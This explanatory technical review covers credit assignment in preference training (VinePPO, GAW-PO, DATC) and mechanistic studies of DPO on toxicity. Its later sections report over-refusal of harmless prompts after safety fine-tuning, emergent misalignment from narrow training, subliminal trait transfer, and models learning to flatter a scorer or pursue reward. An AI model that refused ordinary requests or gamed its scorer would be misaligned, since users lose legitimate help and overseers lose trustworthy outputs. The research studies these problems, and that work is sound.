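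Equal coefficients do not produce equal gradients, however. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) point out that the absolute values of a token's error signal at the logits add up to 2 × (1 − p), where p is the token's probability. The total is 1 for "50", with a probability of 0.5, but 0.002 for an equals sign with a probability of 0.999. This protects much of a sound solution, but it depends on the model's confidence rather than on correctness. A token with a probability of 0.1 in a valid but unusually worded step has a total of 1.8, so it gets a stronger push than the mistaken "50".

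The most direct remedy is to locate the first wrong step. Step-DPO, as Dutulescu and colleagues describe it, does this and then trains on a correct and an incorrect continuation of the same correct opening. For the pens, the pair would be "4 × 15 = 60" and "4 × 15 = 50", both after step 1. This requires a person or a strong model to locate each error, as well as new samples from that point. Other methods try to estimate the credit automatically.

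### Credit from a value function

The value of an unfinished answer is the average score the current model would get if it completed the answer many times from that point. A step's credit is the value after the step minus the value before it. With invented but plausible values, the pen solution looks like this:

| Step | Value after the step | Credit from values | Coefficient from the whole-answer score |
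|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.55 | +0.05 | −0.50 |
| 2 (the error) | 0.05 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.50 |

The value after step 2 is slightly above zero because the model sometimes corrects its own mistakes. Steps 3 to 5 each get a little negative credit for not doing so. The credits add up to −0.50, the final score minus the starting value.

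PPO estimates these values with its value model, also called a value network. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested the accuracy of these estimates in *VinePPO*. They trained two mathematics models, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B, on the MATH and GSM8K problem sets. To get near-exact values, they had the model complete the solution 256 times from each intermediate step and averaged the scores.

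When DeepSeekMath was trained on MATH, few of the value network's predictions were within 0.05 of the true value early on, and the share rose to only 65% later. The network often gave high values to solutions that were almost certain to fail. Another test measured how often the network gave the highest value to the best of five next steps sampled from the same point. For most of training, it did little better than a random choice.

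Yet the network looked well trained by a standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in scores. A network could achieve that largely by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help to rank the steps within one solution. Its errors also grew toward the end of solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the network can rely on memory there, while later steps are more varied.

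These findings help explain why GRPO loses little by omitting a value network. Omitting it also saves a lot of memory, since the network and its optimizer take up 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Credit from sampled continuations

VinePPO replaces the value network with direct sampling. After each reasoning step, the program feeds the unfinished solution back to the model, samples nine continuations and averages their scores to estimate the value at that point. If five of the nine continuations sampled before step 2 succeed and none of the nine sampled after it do, every token in step 2 gets a credit of −0.56. The model doesn't train on the continuations.

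The estimates are right on average but noisy. When the true value is 0.5, the average of nine results is typically off by about 0.17, and the difference between two such averages by about 0.24. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly change the chance of success, which means much of the credit on an individual step is noise. But the estimates came within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time, partly because there are many points from which the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

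VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO, RLOO and a variant of DPO with both models and on both problem sets. Its updates take up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and five times as long for the smaller one. Even so, it matched PPO's best accuracy with 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.5 times less time for the larger model, and with 9 times fewer updates and 3 times less time for the smaller. Every method trained on 64 answers per problem, but VinePPO generated its extra continuations on top of those, so the comparison with GRPO and RLOO isn't at equal computation.

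The comparison with PPO is good evidence for better credit assignment, because the researchers kept the settings they had tuned for PPO and changed only the value estimates. Accuracy on MATH also rose as they increased the number of continuations from one to three to nine. More continuations make the coefficients smaller on average because they reduce the estimation error in them. The main restriction is that hundreds of extra completions must be easy to score, as with maths problems that have a known answer.

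### Reading credit from log-ratios

DPO seems to give each token its share of the credit without an extra step, because its implied reward, beta × Δ(y), adds up one log-ratio per token. If training has lowered the probability of the token "50" from 0.5 to 0.2, its log-ratio is −0.92, while a token whose probability hasn't changed has a log-ratio of 0.

The DPO loss depends only on the sum of the token log-ratios in each answer. A three-token answer with log-ratios of −2, 0 and 0 gives the same loss as one with −1, −1 and 0. Any sensible division of credit among the tokens has to come from training on many pairs, in which mistakes recur in rejected answers while sound steps appear in both chosen and rejected ones.

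Dutulescu and colleagues compare their own method with TIS-DPO, which builds on this idea. In their version of TIS-DPO, they trained one model with DPO and another with the preferences reversed, then used the gap between the two models' log-probabilities to set each token's weight in a further DPO run. This requires two more training runs than ordinary DPO. TIS-DPO averaged 41.3% across 11 benchmarks, compared with 41.0% for ordinary DPO. Variation between runs could produce this difference, and the TIS-DPO run also used a modified loss. A smaller average push is an unlikely explanation because the weights were normalized within each answer.

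### Gradient agreement with preferred answers

GAW-PO doesn't try to find the wrong token. For each token of a rejected answer, it estimates whether pushing that token down would also push preferred answers down. The score is a gradient inner product, which the program computes once with the preferred answer from the same pair and once with the average over all preferred answers in the dataset. It keeps the larger of the two, s, and gives the token the weight

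σ(−s / largest absolute s in that answer).

The program then multiplies each rejected token's log-ratio in DPO's margin by the token's weight. The fraction in the formula lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. A token whose gradient is unrelated to those of the preferred answers gets 0.5, and even a token whose gradient conflicts with theirs as much as possible keeps less than three quarters of its DPO push. In the pen example, "36 + 50 = 86" would get a low weight if making it less likely also made correct addition in the preferred solution less likely.

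To compute the preferred answer's gradient, the program divides each token's part by 2 × (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. Otherwise a few surprising tokens would dominate. The program measures the gradients on a small low-rank adapter instead of the full model. The weights are computed from the model before preference training and stay fixed. Computing them for 209,000 pairs took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run.

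Dutulescu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model from its SFT checkpoint. With beta at 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 42.0% on the 11 benchmarks, about one point above DPO. But GAW-PO used a learning rate of 0.00001 in this comparison, five times the rate for DPO. When both methods used the higher rate, they performed similarly at the larger values of beta, so the gain may come more from the learning rate than from the weights.

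The methods' results diverged when beta was 0.01 or lower. At 0.002, the log-ratio difference must reach 1,000 for the margin to reach 2, so DPO's updates stay almost at full strength, and its benchmark scores collapsed. GAW-PO had its best average score at 0.002. The researchers also ran two controls at that setting, one that gave every rejected token GAW-PO's average weight of 0.489 and one that drew the weights at random.

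| Weights on rejected tokens (beta 0.002) | Average of 11 benchmarks | MATH | HumanEval+ (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.8% | 76.6% | 75.4% |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.7% | 76.7% | 62.4% |
| Random | 44.5% | 76.6% | 53.9% |

Halving the push on every rejected token was enough to prevent the collapse. This control is the same as DPO-Shift with f at 0.489, so most of the benefit comes from a smaller push. Weighting the tokens selectively instead of equally added 2.1 points, and more than half of that came from HumanEval+. The HumanEval+ gain is fragile. When the researchers replaced the single dataset average with the averages of two clusters of preferred answers, the score fell to 63.0%, but with four clusters it was back at 75.6%. On the mathematics benchmarks, where a single wrong step most clearly decides the score, selective weights did no better than equal ones.

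### Gradients of the reward model

Token credit can also come from the reward model. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced DATC, which adjusts GRPO's coefficients using the reward model. A reward model receives each token as a vector, and one backward pass gives the gradient of its score with respect to each vector. DATC uses these gradients to estimate how much the score would change if a different token were at a given position. It then checks whether GRPO's update at that position would raise or lower the estimated score.

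Suppose "60" and "50" each have a probability of 0.5 and, according to the slopes, "60" is worth 1 more than their average and "50" is worth 1 less. Multiplying these differences by the probabilities gives the direction in the logits that raises the score, (0.5, −0.5). The model sampled "50", whose error signal is (−0.5, 0.5). Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results gives −0.5, so making "50" more likely would lower the score. If GRPO's advantage is −1, its push makes "50" less likely and the predicted gain is +0.5. At a position where all the likely tokens are equally good, the predicted gain is zero.

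A softmax over the predicted gains turns them into weights that average 1 across the answer. In the main experiments, each weight also had to lie between 0.25 and 4. Because the weights are positive, DATC can concentrate the update on the mistake but can't reverse its direction for any token. It still pushes down the probability of sound steps in a poorly scored answer, with at least a quarter of GRPO's strength.

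Hu and colleagues used LoRA to train Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They started from both the base models, after light SFT, and the official instruction-tuned versions. GPT-4.1 judged the trained models' answers against those of a reference model.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B base | 37.4% | 49.6% | 28.5% | 39.3% |
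| Qwen3-14B instruct | 72.8% | 73.7% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 9.7% | 12.6% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 21.6% | 27.1% | 8.4% | 9.4% |

The gains for the instruction-tuned Qwen model are smaller than the variation between DATC runs. For the Qwen base model, seven human evaluators confirmed the improvement. They compared four methods on 120 prompts, preferring DATC's answer on 65% and GRPO's on 17%. DATC increased GPU time by only 5.7% to 9.1%.

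A smaller average coefficient can't explain these gains, because the weights average 1. Shuffling the weights within each answer keeps their sizes but breaks their link to particular tokens. This lowered the AlpacaEval score to 32.6%, below plain GRPO, so it matters which tokens get the large weights.

DATC may still produce a larger total gradient than GRPO, even though its average coefficient is the same, because its predicted gains are largest where the model is uncertain, and uncertain tokens have large error signals. Shuffling can't separate this effect from that of the credit, because it removes both. Another control kept only the sizes of the two vectors and ignored their directions, and the AlpacaEval score dropped to 1.5%. But that control gives uncertain tokens more weight in good answers and less in bad ones, so the drop mainly shows that badly placed weights do damage. Matching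 the total gradient size of the two methods would be a cleaner test.

DATC's token score measures what the reward model responds to, which may differ from what is correct. If the reward model gives higher scores to a confident tone, confident words get the credit. The method also needs access to the reward model's gradients, and the two models must share a vocabulary. Hu and colleagues tested it on general instructions and left training with specialized reward models for mathematics and code to future work.

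### Sentences first, then tokens

Chen and colleagues doubt that dividing credit more finely is always better. People judge whether a claim is right or a refusal is appropriate, and these judgments concern sentences more than single tokens. A reward model trained on such judgments is noisy, and dividing its score very finely can amplify the noise.

Their method, S2T-RLHF, first divides the score among sentences. It deletes one word at a time from a sentence, in up to three versions, and records how the reward model's score and the sentence's internal representation change. A rule modelled on bargaining theory then divides the reward in a way that avoids leaving any sentence with almost nothing. Within each sentence, a small network that trains alongside the language model assigns a share to each token. The final coefficient is

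advantage × ((1 − λ) + λ × clipped relative share),

where a relative share of 1 is average. With λ at 0.5, a token with twice the average share gets 1.5 times the ordinary coefficient, and clipping limits larger shares.

The main experiment trained Gemma-2-9B with PPO and a 2-billion-parameter reward model on Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4o-mini preferred S2T-RLHF's answers to those of standard RLHF in about 53% of comparisons and the standard answers in 36.5%. In a separate set of comparisons against standard RLHF, the researchers replaced each part of the method with something simpler. The table gives the results of this second set.

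| Division among sentences | Division within sentences | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Trained network | 53.3% | 38.3% |
| Equal | Trained network | 51.4% | 38.8% |
| By length | Trained network | 51.1% | 41.3% |
| Bargaining | Simpler trained rule | 52.9% | 38.5% |
| Bargaining | Equal | 48.5% | 39.1% |

Estimating each sentence's influence accounts for most of the 81.5% increase in time per training step, but giving all sentences equal shares instead lowered performance by only about two points. Training the token network in advance didn't make learning more stable. Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to structured regularization, meaning that the method spreads a noisy signal in a controlled way, rather than to more precise token credit.

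The evidence for greater stability is mixed. Early in training, the objective changed by an average of 0.001 from step to step, compared with 0.011 for standard RLHF, but the reported spreads (0.013 and 0.034) are larger than the averages. Late in training, the model had moved further from the reference model than under standard RLHF, so a smaller overall change doesn't explain its higher win rate.

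Token credit could be tested more directly on problems with checkable answers. Researchers could take solutions with one known error, estimate the true value of each step from 256 continuations, as Kazemnejad et al. did, and check whether the weights from GAW-PO, DATC or S2T-RLHF are largest where the value drops. Dutulescu et al. and Hu et al. show a few answers in which the large weights fall on sensible tokens. In one, the token that opens a code block gets a large weight when the prompt forbids any text besides the data, and a small one when it doesn't. A few chosen examples can't establish how often large weights fall on the mistake.

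## Checking what changed inside the model and on other prompts

Training turns a score into a small change to each weight, whether the score applies to a token, a sentence or a whole answer. The gradient doesn't identify which weights are responsible for a bad answer, and training can make the answer rare without removing the mechanism that produces it. That mechanism may become active again on a prompt that nobody tested.

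### Why a slope doesn't identify a cause

The slope of a logit with respect to a weight predicts how a small change in the weight would affect the logit, not how much the weight contributed to it. Suppose the logit of a bad answer is w₁ × h₁ + w₂ × h₂, where the weights w₁ and w₂ are 3 and 0 and the hidden-state entries h₁ and h₂ are 1 and 10. The logit is 3, and all of it comes from the w₁ term. But the slope is 1 for w₁ and 10 for w₂, so it is ten times as large for the weight that contributed nothing.

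Many changes to these two weights would lower the logit to 0. The table compares three. The last column gives the logit on another prompt, where h₁ is still 1 but h₂ is 0.

| Change | w₁ | w₂ | Logit on the training prompt | Logit on the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| In proportion to the slopes, as in plain gradient descent | 2.97 | −0.297 | 0 | 2.97 |
| Equal for both weights, as in Adam's first step | 2.73 | −0.273 | 0 | 2.73 |
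| Only w₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three changes work equally well on the training prompt, but only the last one removes the source of the bad answer. Both optimizers leave most of w₁ in place and use w₂ to cancel its effect, so the bad answer is almost as likely as before on the other prompt, where w₂ has no effect. A real model has billions of weights and far fewer training pairs, so many more combinations of changes can fit the same data.

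The size of a weight change and the share of weights that changed are therefore poor guides to causes. Interventions give better evidence. Ablation switches off part of a model, often by setting its activations to zero. Activation patching replaces some activations with those from another run or another version of the model. The rest of the model keeps its weights, so any difference in the output comes from the replacement. In the example, setting w₁ to zero lowers the logit from 3 to 0, while setting w₂ to zero changes nothing. Multiplying each weight by its slope would give the same result here, but only because the example is linear. In a deep network, slopes reliably predict only the effects of small changes, and removing a component is usually a large change.

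### How GPT-2 avoided toxic text after DPO

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined whether DPO removes the source of toxic text in GPT-2 medium, an early model with 355 million parameters, or works around it. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's last-layer activations, and it separated toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. Then they looked for MLP neurons whose output vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. When they multiplied these vectors by the unembedding matrix, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly insults and swear words.

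Subtracting just one of these toxic output vectors from the last layer's activations made GPT-2's output less toxic. The researchers had GPT-2 continue 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, and an automatic classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. The average score was 0.453 without the subtraction and 0.305 with it.

For DPO, the researchers built 24,576 pairs from Wikipedia sentences. The preferred answer was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the rejected one was a continuation steered toward toxicity with the probe. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and lowered the toxicity score to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. Every parameter vector, including the toxic output vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO, where 1 means the same direction.

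The toxic neurons had become less active because their input had changed. Small changes in the earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the directions that activate these neurons. To the researchers' surprise, most output vectors in the preceding layers had moved in the opposite direction to the offset. They explain this by GPT-2's activation function, which gives inactive neurons a small negative activation instead of zero. If a neuron's activation is −0.05 and one entry of its output vector changes by −0.02, the change adds 0.001 to that entry of the residual stream, and a thousand such neurons add 1.

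Backpropagation explains the direction of these changes. The gradient for a neuron's output vector is the error signal times the neuron's activation, so a negative activation reverses the update. When the model runs, it multiplies the changed vector by the negative activation, which reverses the effect again. Because the two reversals cancel, thousands of neurons that had little to do with toxic text can all help to suppress it.

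Lee and colleagues then tried to bring the toxicity back. They chose the seven neurons whose output vectors were closest to the probe and multiplied their input weights by 10. Perplexity in the table measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 |
| After DPO, with seven neurons amplified | 0.458 | 23.30 |

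This shows that the trained model still contained what it needed to produce toxic text, but not that DPO had reduced toxicity by making these seven neurons less active. Multiplying their input weights by 10 may make the neurons far more active than they were in the original GPT-2, which could raise toxicity even if DPO had reduced it in some other way. Amplifying the same neurons in the original model would show how much toxicity the intervention adds by itself.

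### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, used activation patching to measure how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity comes from toxic neurons. They trained four models with DPO on the same toxicity pairs. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO, changing nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by lowering those neurons' activations, patching them should reduce toxicity almost as much as DPO does.

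| Model | Original | Toxic neurons patched | Four neuron groups patched | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

In GPT-2, DPO lowered the toxicity score by 0.335 and patching lowered it by 0.080, so the toxic neurons account for 24% of the reduction. They account for about 17% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. The scores for GPT-2 differ from Lee and colleagues' because the two studies used different toxicity classifiers.

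The rest of the reduction came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. The average shift in activation ranged from 0.66% in Llama to 16.7% in Mistral. The shifts in 52% to 58% of neurons moved the residual stream away from the toxic direction, and the others moved it toward that direction. These effects partly cancelled, leaving a net reduction in toxicity.

The helpful neurons fall into four groups, based on whether their output vectors point toward or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO. DPO lowered the activations of neurons that point toward toxicity and raised those of neurons that point away from it. Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma.

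That result is less surprising because the four groups together contain every neuron that shifted in the helpful direction, which is more than half of all MLP neurons, and patching them leaves out the shifts that worked against DPO. Patching also slightly lowered the overlap between the models' text and real Wikipedia sentences. Each group's contribution is uncertain because the researchers added the groups in a fixed order. In Llama, the first group lowered toxicity by 0.008 and the last by 0.113, but the last group might have lowered it less if they had patched it alone.

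Both results can be right because the two studies tested different things. Lee and colleagues showed that amplifying a few neurons can bring toxic text back, while Yang, Sondej and colleagues showed that suppressing the most toxic neurons is not enough to match DPO. If developers repaired only the neurons that can restore a behaviour, they might miss most of what training had changed.

Another experiment shows that DPO's weights are only one of several ways to get this behaviour. Without any training, Yang, Sondej and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1%, lowering them if the neuron's output vector pointed toward toxicity and raising them if it pointed away. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, but overlap with the Wikipedia text fell somewhat further.

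### Refusals that spread to harmless prompts

An update on one pair also changes answers to other prompts, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. If the gradients for refusing two prompts have a positive inner product, a small step toward refusing one also makes the model more likely to refuse the other.

A model that has learned to refuse requests for help with violence may also refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. This over-refusal is common. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, reproduced it in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and in Llama 3 8B, using SFT with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models then gave safe responses to over 90% of toxic prompts, but also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that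 looked toxic.

The change began before it was visible in the answers. The researchers tracked the total probability of a fixed list of refusal phrases in the smallest model. For an ordinary prompt about how hurricanes form, that total reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training, even though the overall quality of the model's answers had not dropped.

To explain the spread, Lu and colleagues estimated the size of the kernel in Ren and Sutherland's formula for each of several pairs of prompts. It was high between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts and stayed fairly stable throughout SFT. The measurements cover the first token of the answer and 25 prompts of each kind. They show how strongly two prompts are linked, but because a size has no sign, they don't show whether training on one prompt raises or lowers the probability of a particular answer to the other.

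The researchers then tested the explanation by weakening the link. Before SFT, they trained the lower layers to produce more distinct activations for toxic and seemingly toxic prompts. As a control, they added the same seemingly toxic prompts to ordinary SFT, paired with helpful answers. The table shows the share of harmless prompts the model answered on OR-Bench, a test set that the extra training did not use, and the share of its responses to toxic prompts that were safe.

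| Model and training | Harmless prompts answered | Safe responses to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary SFT | 34% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmless examples added to SFT | 53% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompts separated before SFT | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary SFT | 59% | 93% |
| Llama 3 8B, harmless examples added to SFT | 59% | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompts separated before SFT | 85% | 91% |

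The kernel between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts fell substantially, and so did over-refusal, which is stronger evidence than the original correlation. But the extra stage also changed the models in other ways. An automatic judge preferred the separated models' answers to the ordinary SFT models' answers in only about 46% of comparisons, and the separated models scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test. We should expect DPO to spread refusals in a similar way when they are the preferred answers to toxic prompts, though these experiments used only SFT.

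### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Training sometimes changes a model's answers to prompts that don't obviously resemble the training data. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked whether the original model's activations could predict which prompts would be affected.

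Researchers fine-tuned models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the original model's activations on that prompt were from its average activations on the training prompts. GPT-5.4 scored how harmful the fine-tuned models' answers were. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. For the original models' answers, the correlation was −0.07.

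This correlation overstates how predictable individual prompts are, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Still, the result fits the structure of gradients. A weight matrix's gradient at one position is the outer product of an input and an error signal, so the inner product of two such gradients is the similarity of the inputs times the similarity of the error signals. Activation distance reflects only the similarity of the inputs, which may be why it predicts the spread well but not perfectly.

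The rate of misaligned answers depended on the format of the training data as well as its content. Changing the format but keeping the meaning, for example by turning bad medical advice into code, lowered the rate by 52.5% on average.

Earlier research had suggested that misaligned models share a direction in their activations, whatever data caused the misalignment. Li and colleagues found a shared direction for similar datasets but not in general. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on medical advice reduced misaligned answers, but removing the insecure-code direction increased them.

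Other evidence suggests that some of the same components do matter across fine-tuned models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, by their contribution in three separately fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-3B. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every copy. Heads in the same location may still affect behaviour differently, and the study tests location and effect separately.

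The cause of the broad change remains disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three competing explanations: fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona already in the model, the model responds to the intent implied by the data, or the training process favours broad solutions over narrow ones. In principle, a model could learn to give bad medical advice without changing elsewhere. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions like this by varying the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong examples of runs that fitted the training data equally well but left the model better aligned elsewhere, though such solutions may still exist.

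Preference pairs can have the same effect on a reward model. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss on 1,000 pairs from a single domain, medical or financial advice, in which the preferred answer was harmful. The reward model then also preferred harmful answers to general questions. A control was trained on medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was preferred. It did not show this effect, so the effect came from the content of the pairs and not from the training procedure alone. If developers used such a reward model in policy-gradient training, its errors could enter the coefficients for prompts far from medicine or finance.

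### Traits carried by unrelated text

Text can pass a trait from one model to another even when it has no visible connection to that trait. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love an animal, such as cats, and had it generate sequences of numbers. After fine-tuning on the filtered numbers, a student model could name the teacher's favourite animal as its own. The researchers called this subliminal learning and presented a theorem about a single step of gradient descent.

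A small example shows the idea behind the theorem. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and a small training step changes two of the teacher's weights by (0.3, 0.1), which strengthens a trait. On an unrelated input, the slopes of the output with respect to these weights are (1, −2), so the step raises the teacher's output by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. To imitate the teacher, the student moves its weights along 0.1 × (1, −2) = (0.1, −0.2). The inner product of the two changes is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, which is the square of the difference in output. A square is never negative, so the student's step can't point away from the teacher's, whatever the input. To a first approximation, the student's step therefore strengthens the trait or leaves it unchanged.

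The guarantee depends on a shared starting point, small changes and a single gradient step. After the student's first step, its slopes differ from those at the starting point, so later steps could weaken the trait. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests longer training in a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

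Over 100 runs, the student reached an average accuracy of 55% on real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. The gradient for imitating the teacher and the gradient for recognizing digits had a positive inner product on 78% of steps. Their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, so they were almost at right angles, but the small effects of this alignment added up over many steps.

The researchers then removed the part of each imitation gradient that also improved digit recognition. Accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the teacher's extra outputs just as well as before. This is good evidence that the shared part of the gradient caused the learning. However, the researchers left the gradient unchanged on steps that worsened digit recognition, so those steps may account for part of the low accuracy.

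Researchers disagree about the conditions for transfer in language models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must share their initial weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer without shared initial weights, although it was much weaker. The table gives results for number sequences from Pythia models with 160 million parameters. A run counts as a clear transfer if the student was more likely to name the target animal than every control student was.

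| What teacher and student shared | Runs with clear transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The theorem's condition of a shared start is thus sufficient in its setting but not necessary in practice. In these models, part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. Synthetic sequences that matched only those frequencies kept 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same Pythia model, and 5% to 36% in OLMo models with 1 billion parameters. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that suggests a more concentrated signal. Most of the transfer disappeared when researchers excluded the few positions where teachers with different traits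 would predict different tokens.

Researchers also disagree about the role of LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer in Qwen2.5-7B was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues observed transfer with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, so LoRA is not always necessary, but their model was far smaller.

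Nief and colleagues' other experiments show how much a result can depend on the test prompt. In one, the student trained with Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction that begins by telling the model it is Qwen. With that prompt at test time, 50.4% of the student's answers mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite. Without it, 12.9% did, compared with 8.9% before training, so a test without the prompt would have missed most of the change. For cats and eagles, the researchers recovered most of the effect by switching the LoRA adapter on only at the word "Qwen". Switching it on everywhere except that word produced very little of the effect.

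None of these experiments used DPO, but they matter for preference data because developers often take answers from other models. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text that researchers had filtered. Reading the answers in a preference dataset may therefore not reveal everything a model will learn from them.

### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

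Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* argues that we can't assume a model has learned to want reward just because its developers used reward to train it. In policy-gradient training, the model doesn't receive the reward as an input. The reward only scales the update. Adding 100 to every score, for example, raises the total reward but, like any baseline, leaves the expected update the same. The update strengthens whatever computation made the rewarded answer more likely, so a model rewarded for correct proofs might learn to check its steps, to imitate a textbook or to predict what the scorer will accept.

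A strong reply is that reward, even if it is only a multiplier, still affects which computations a long run strengthens. Suppose a scorer prefers the correct answer on 95% of prompts and a flattering wrong answer on the other 5%. A model that aims for correctness scores badly on that 5%, while one that predicts the scorer's judgment scores well on every prompt. Whenever the model samples flattering wrong answers on those prompts, the updates strengthen the computations that predict the scorer's judgment. A capable model that has learned how its answers are scored could come to pursue high scores in general, even though it never receives the reward as input.

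The strength of this pressure depends on what the model already does. Training can only strengthen computations that influence the sampled answers, and a narrow habit of flattery might earn the same reward as a general aim of scoring well. Reward could therefore become a goal, as the reply shows, but it doesn't have to, as Turner's argument shows.

Experiments with deliberately bad rewards suggest that what a model learns depends on its starting point as well as the reward. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on OpenAI's o3-mini with graders that rewarded incorrect answers on coding, health, law or car maintenance. Misalignment spread beyond those subjects as training progressed, and it was stronger in a version that had never had safety training. But a general tendency to give harmful answers would look the same on these tests as seeking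 reward, so broad misalignment is not evidence that a model seeks reward.

A more direct test would separate the score from the behaviour that usually earns it. Researchers could give a trained model credible information that the scorer now gives higher scores to a different kind of answer, without instructing the model to seek a high score. If the model's answers changed to match the new scoring across many tasks, that would suggest it was pursuing the score. If they stayed the same, a learned habit would be more likely, though the model might also have failed to use or believe the information.

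### Tests after preference training

Held-out test prompts should range from very similar to the training pairs to very different from them. For refusals, these could include new toxic requests, harmless requests that contain words such as "kill", and ordinary questions. Developers should also vary the format and the system prompt, since Li and colleagues and Nief and colleagues found large effects from each. Tracking the probability of refusal phrases can reveal a change before the model starts refusing.

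A control run helps separate the effect of these particular pairs from the effect of training in general. As in the reward-model experiment, developers can train another copy of the model with the same settings on harmless pairs of similar length and subject. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also measures capability, coherence and refusal as well as misalignment, because a model that has become incoherent or refuses everything can otherwise look safer or more dangerous than it is.

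Researchers can find out which components are responsible for a change by patching, which means copying activations from one model into the other. If copying a group's activations from the trained model into the original produces the new behaviour, that group is enough to produce it. If copying the original activations into the trained model removes the new behaviour, the trained model depends on that group. Patching random groups of the same size provides a baseline, which matters when a group contains half of the model's neurons.

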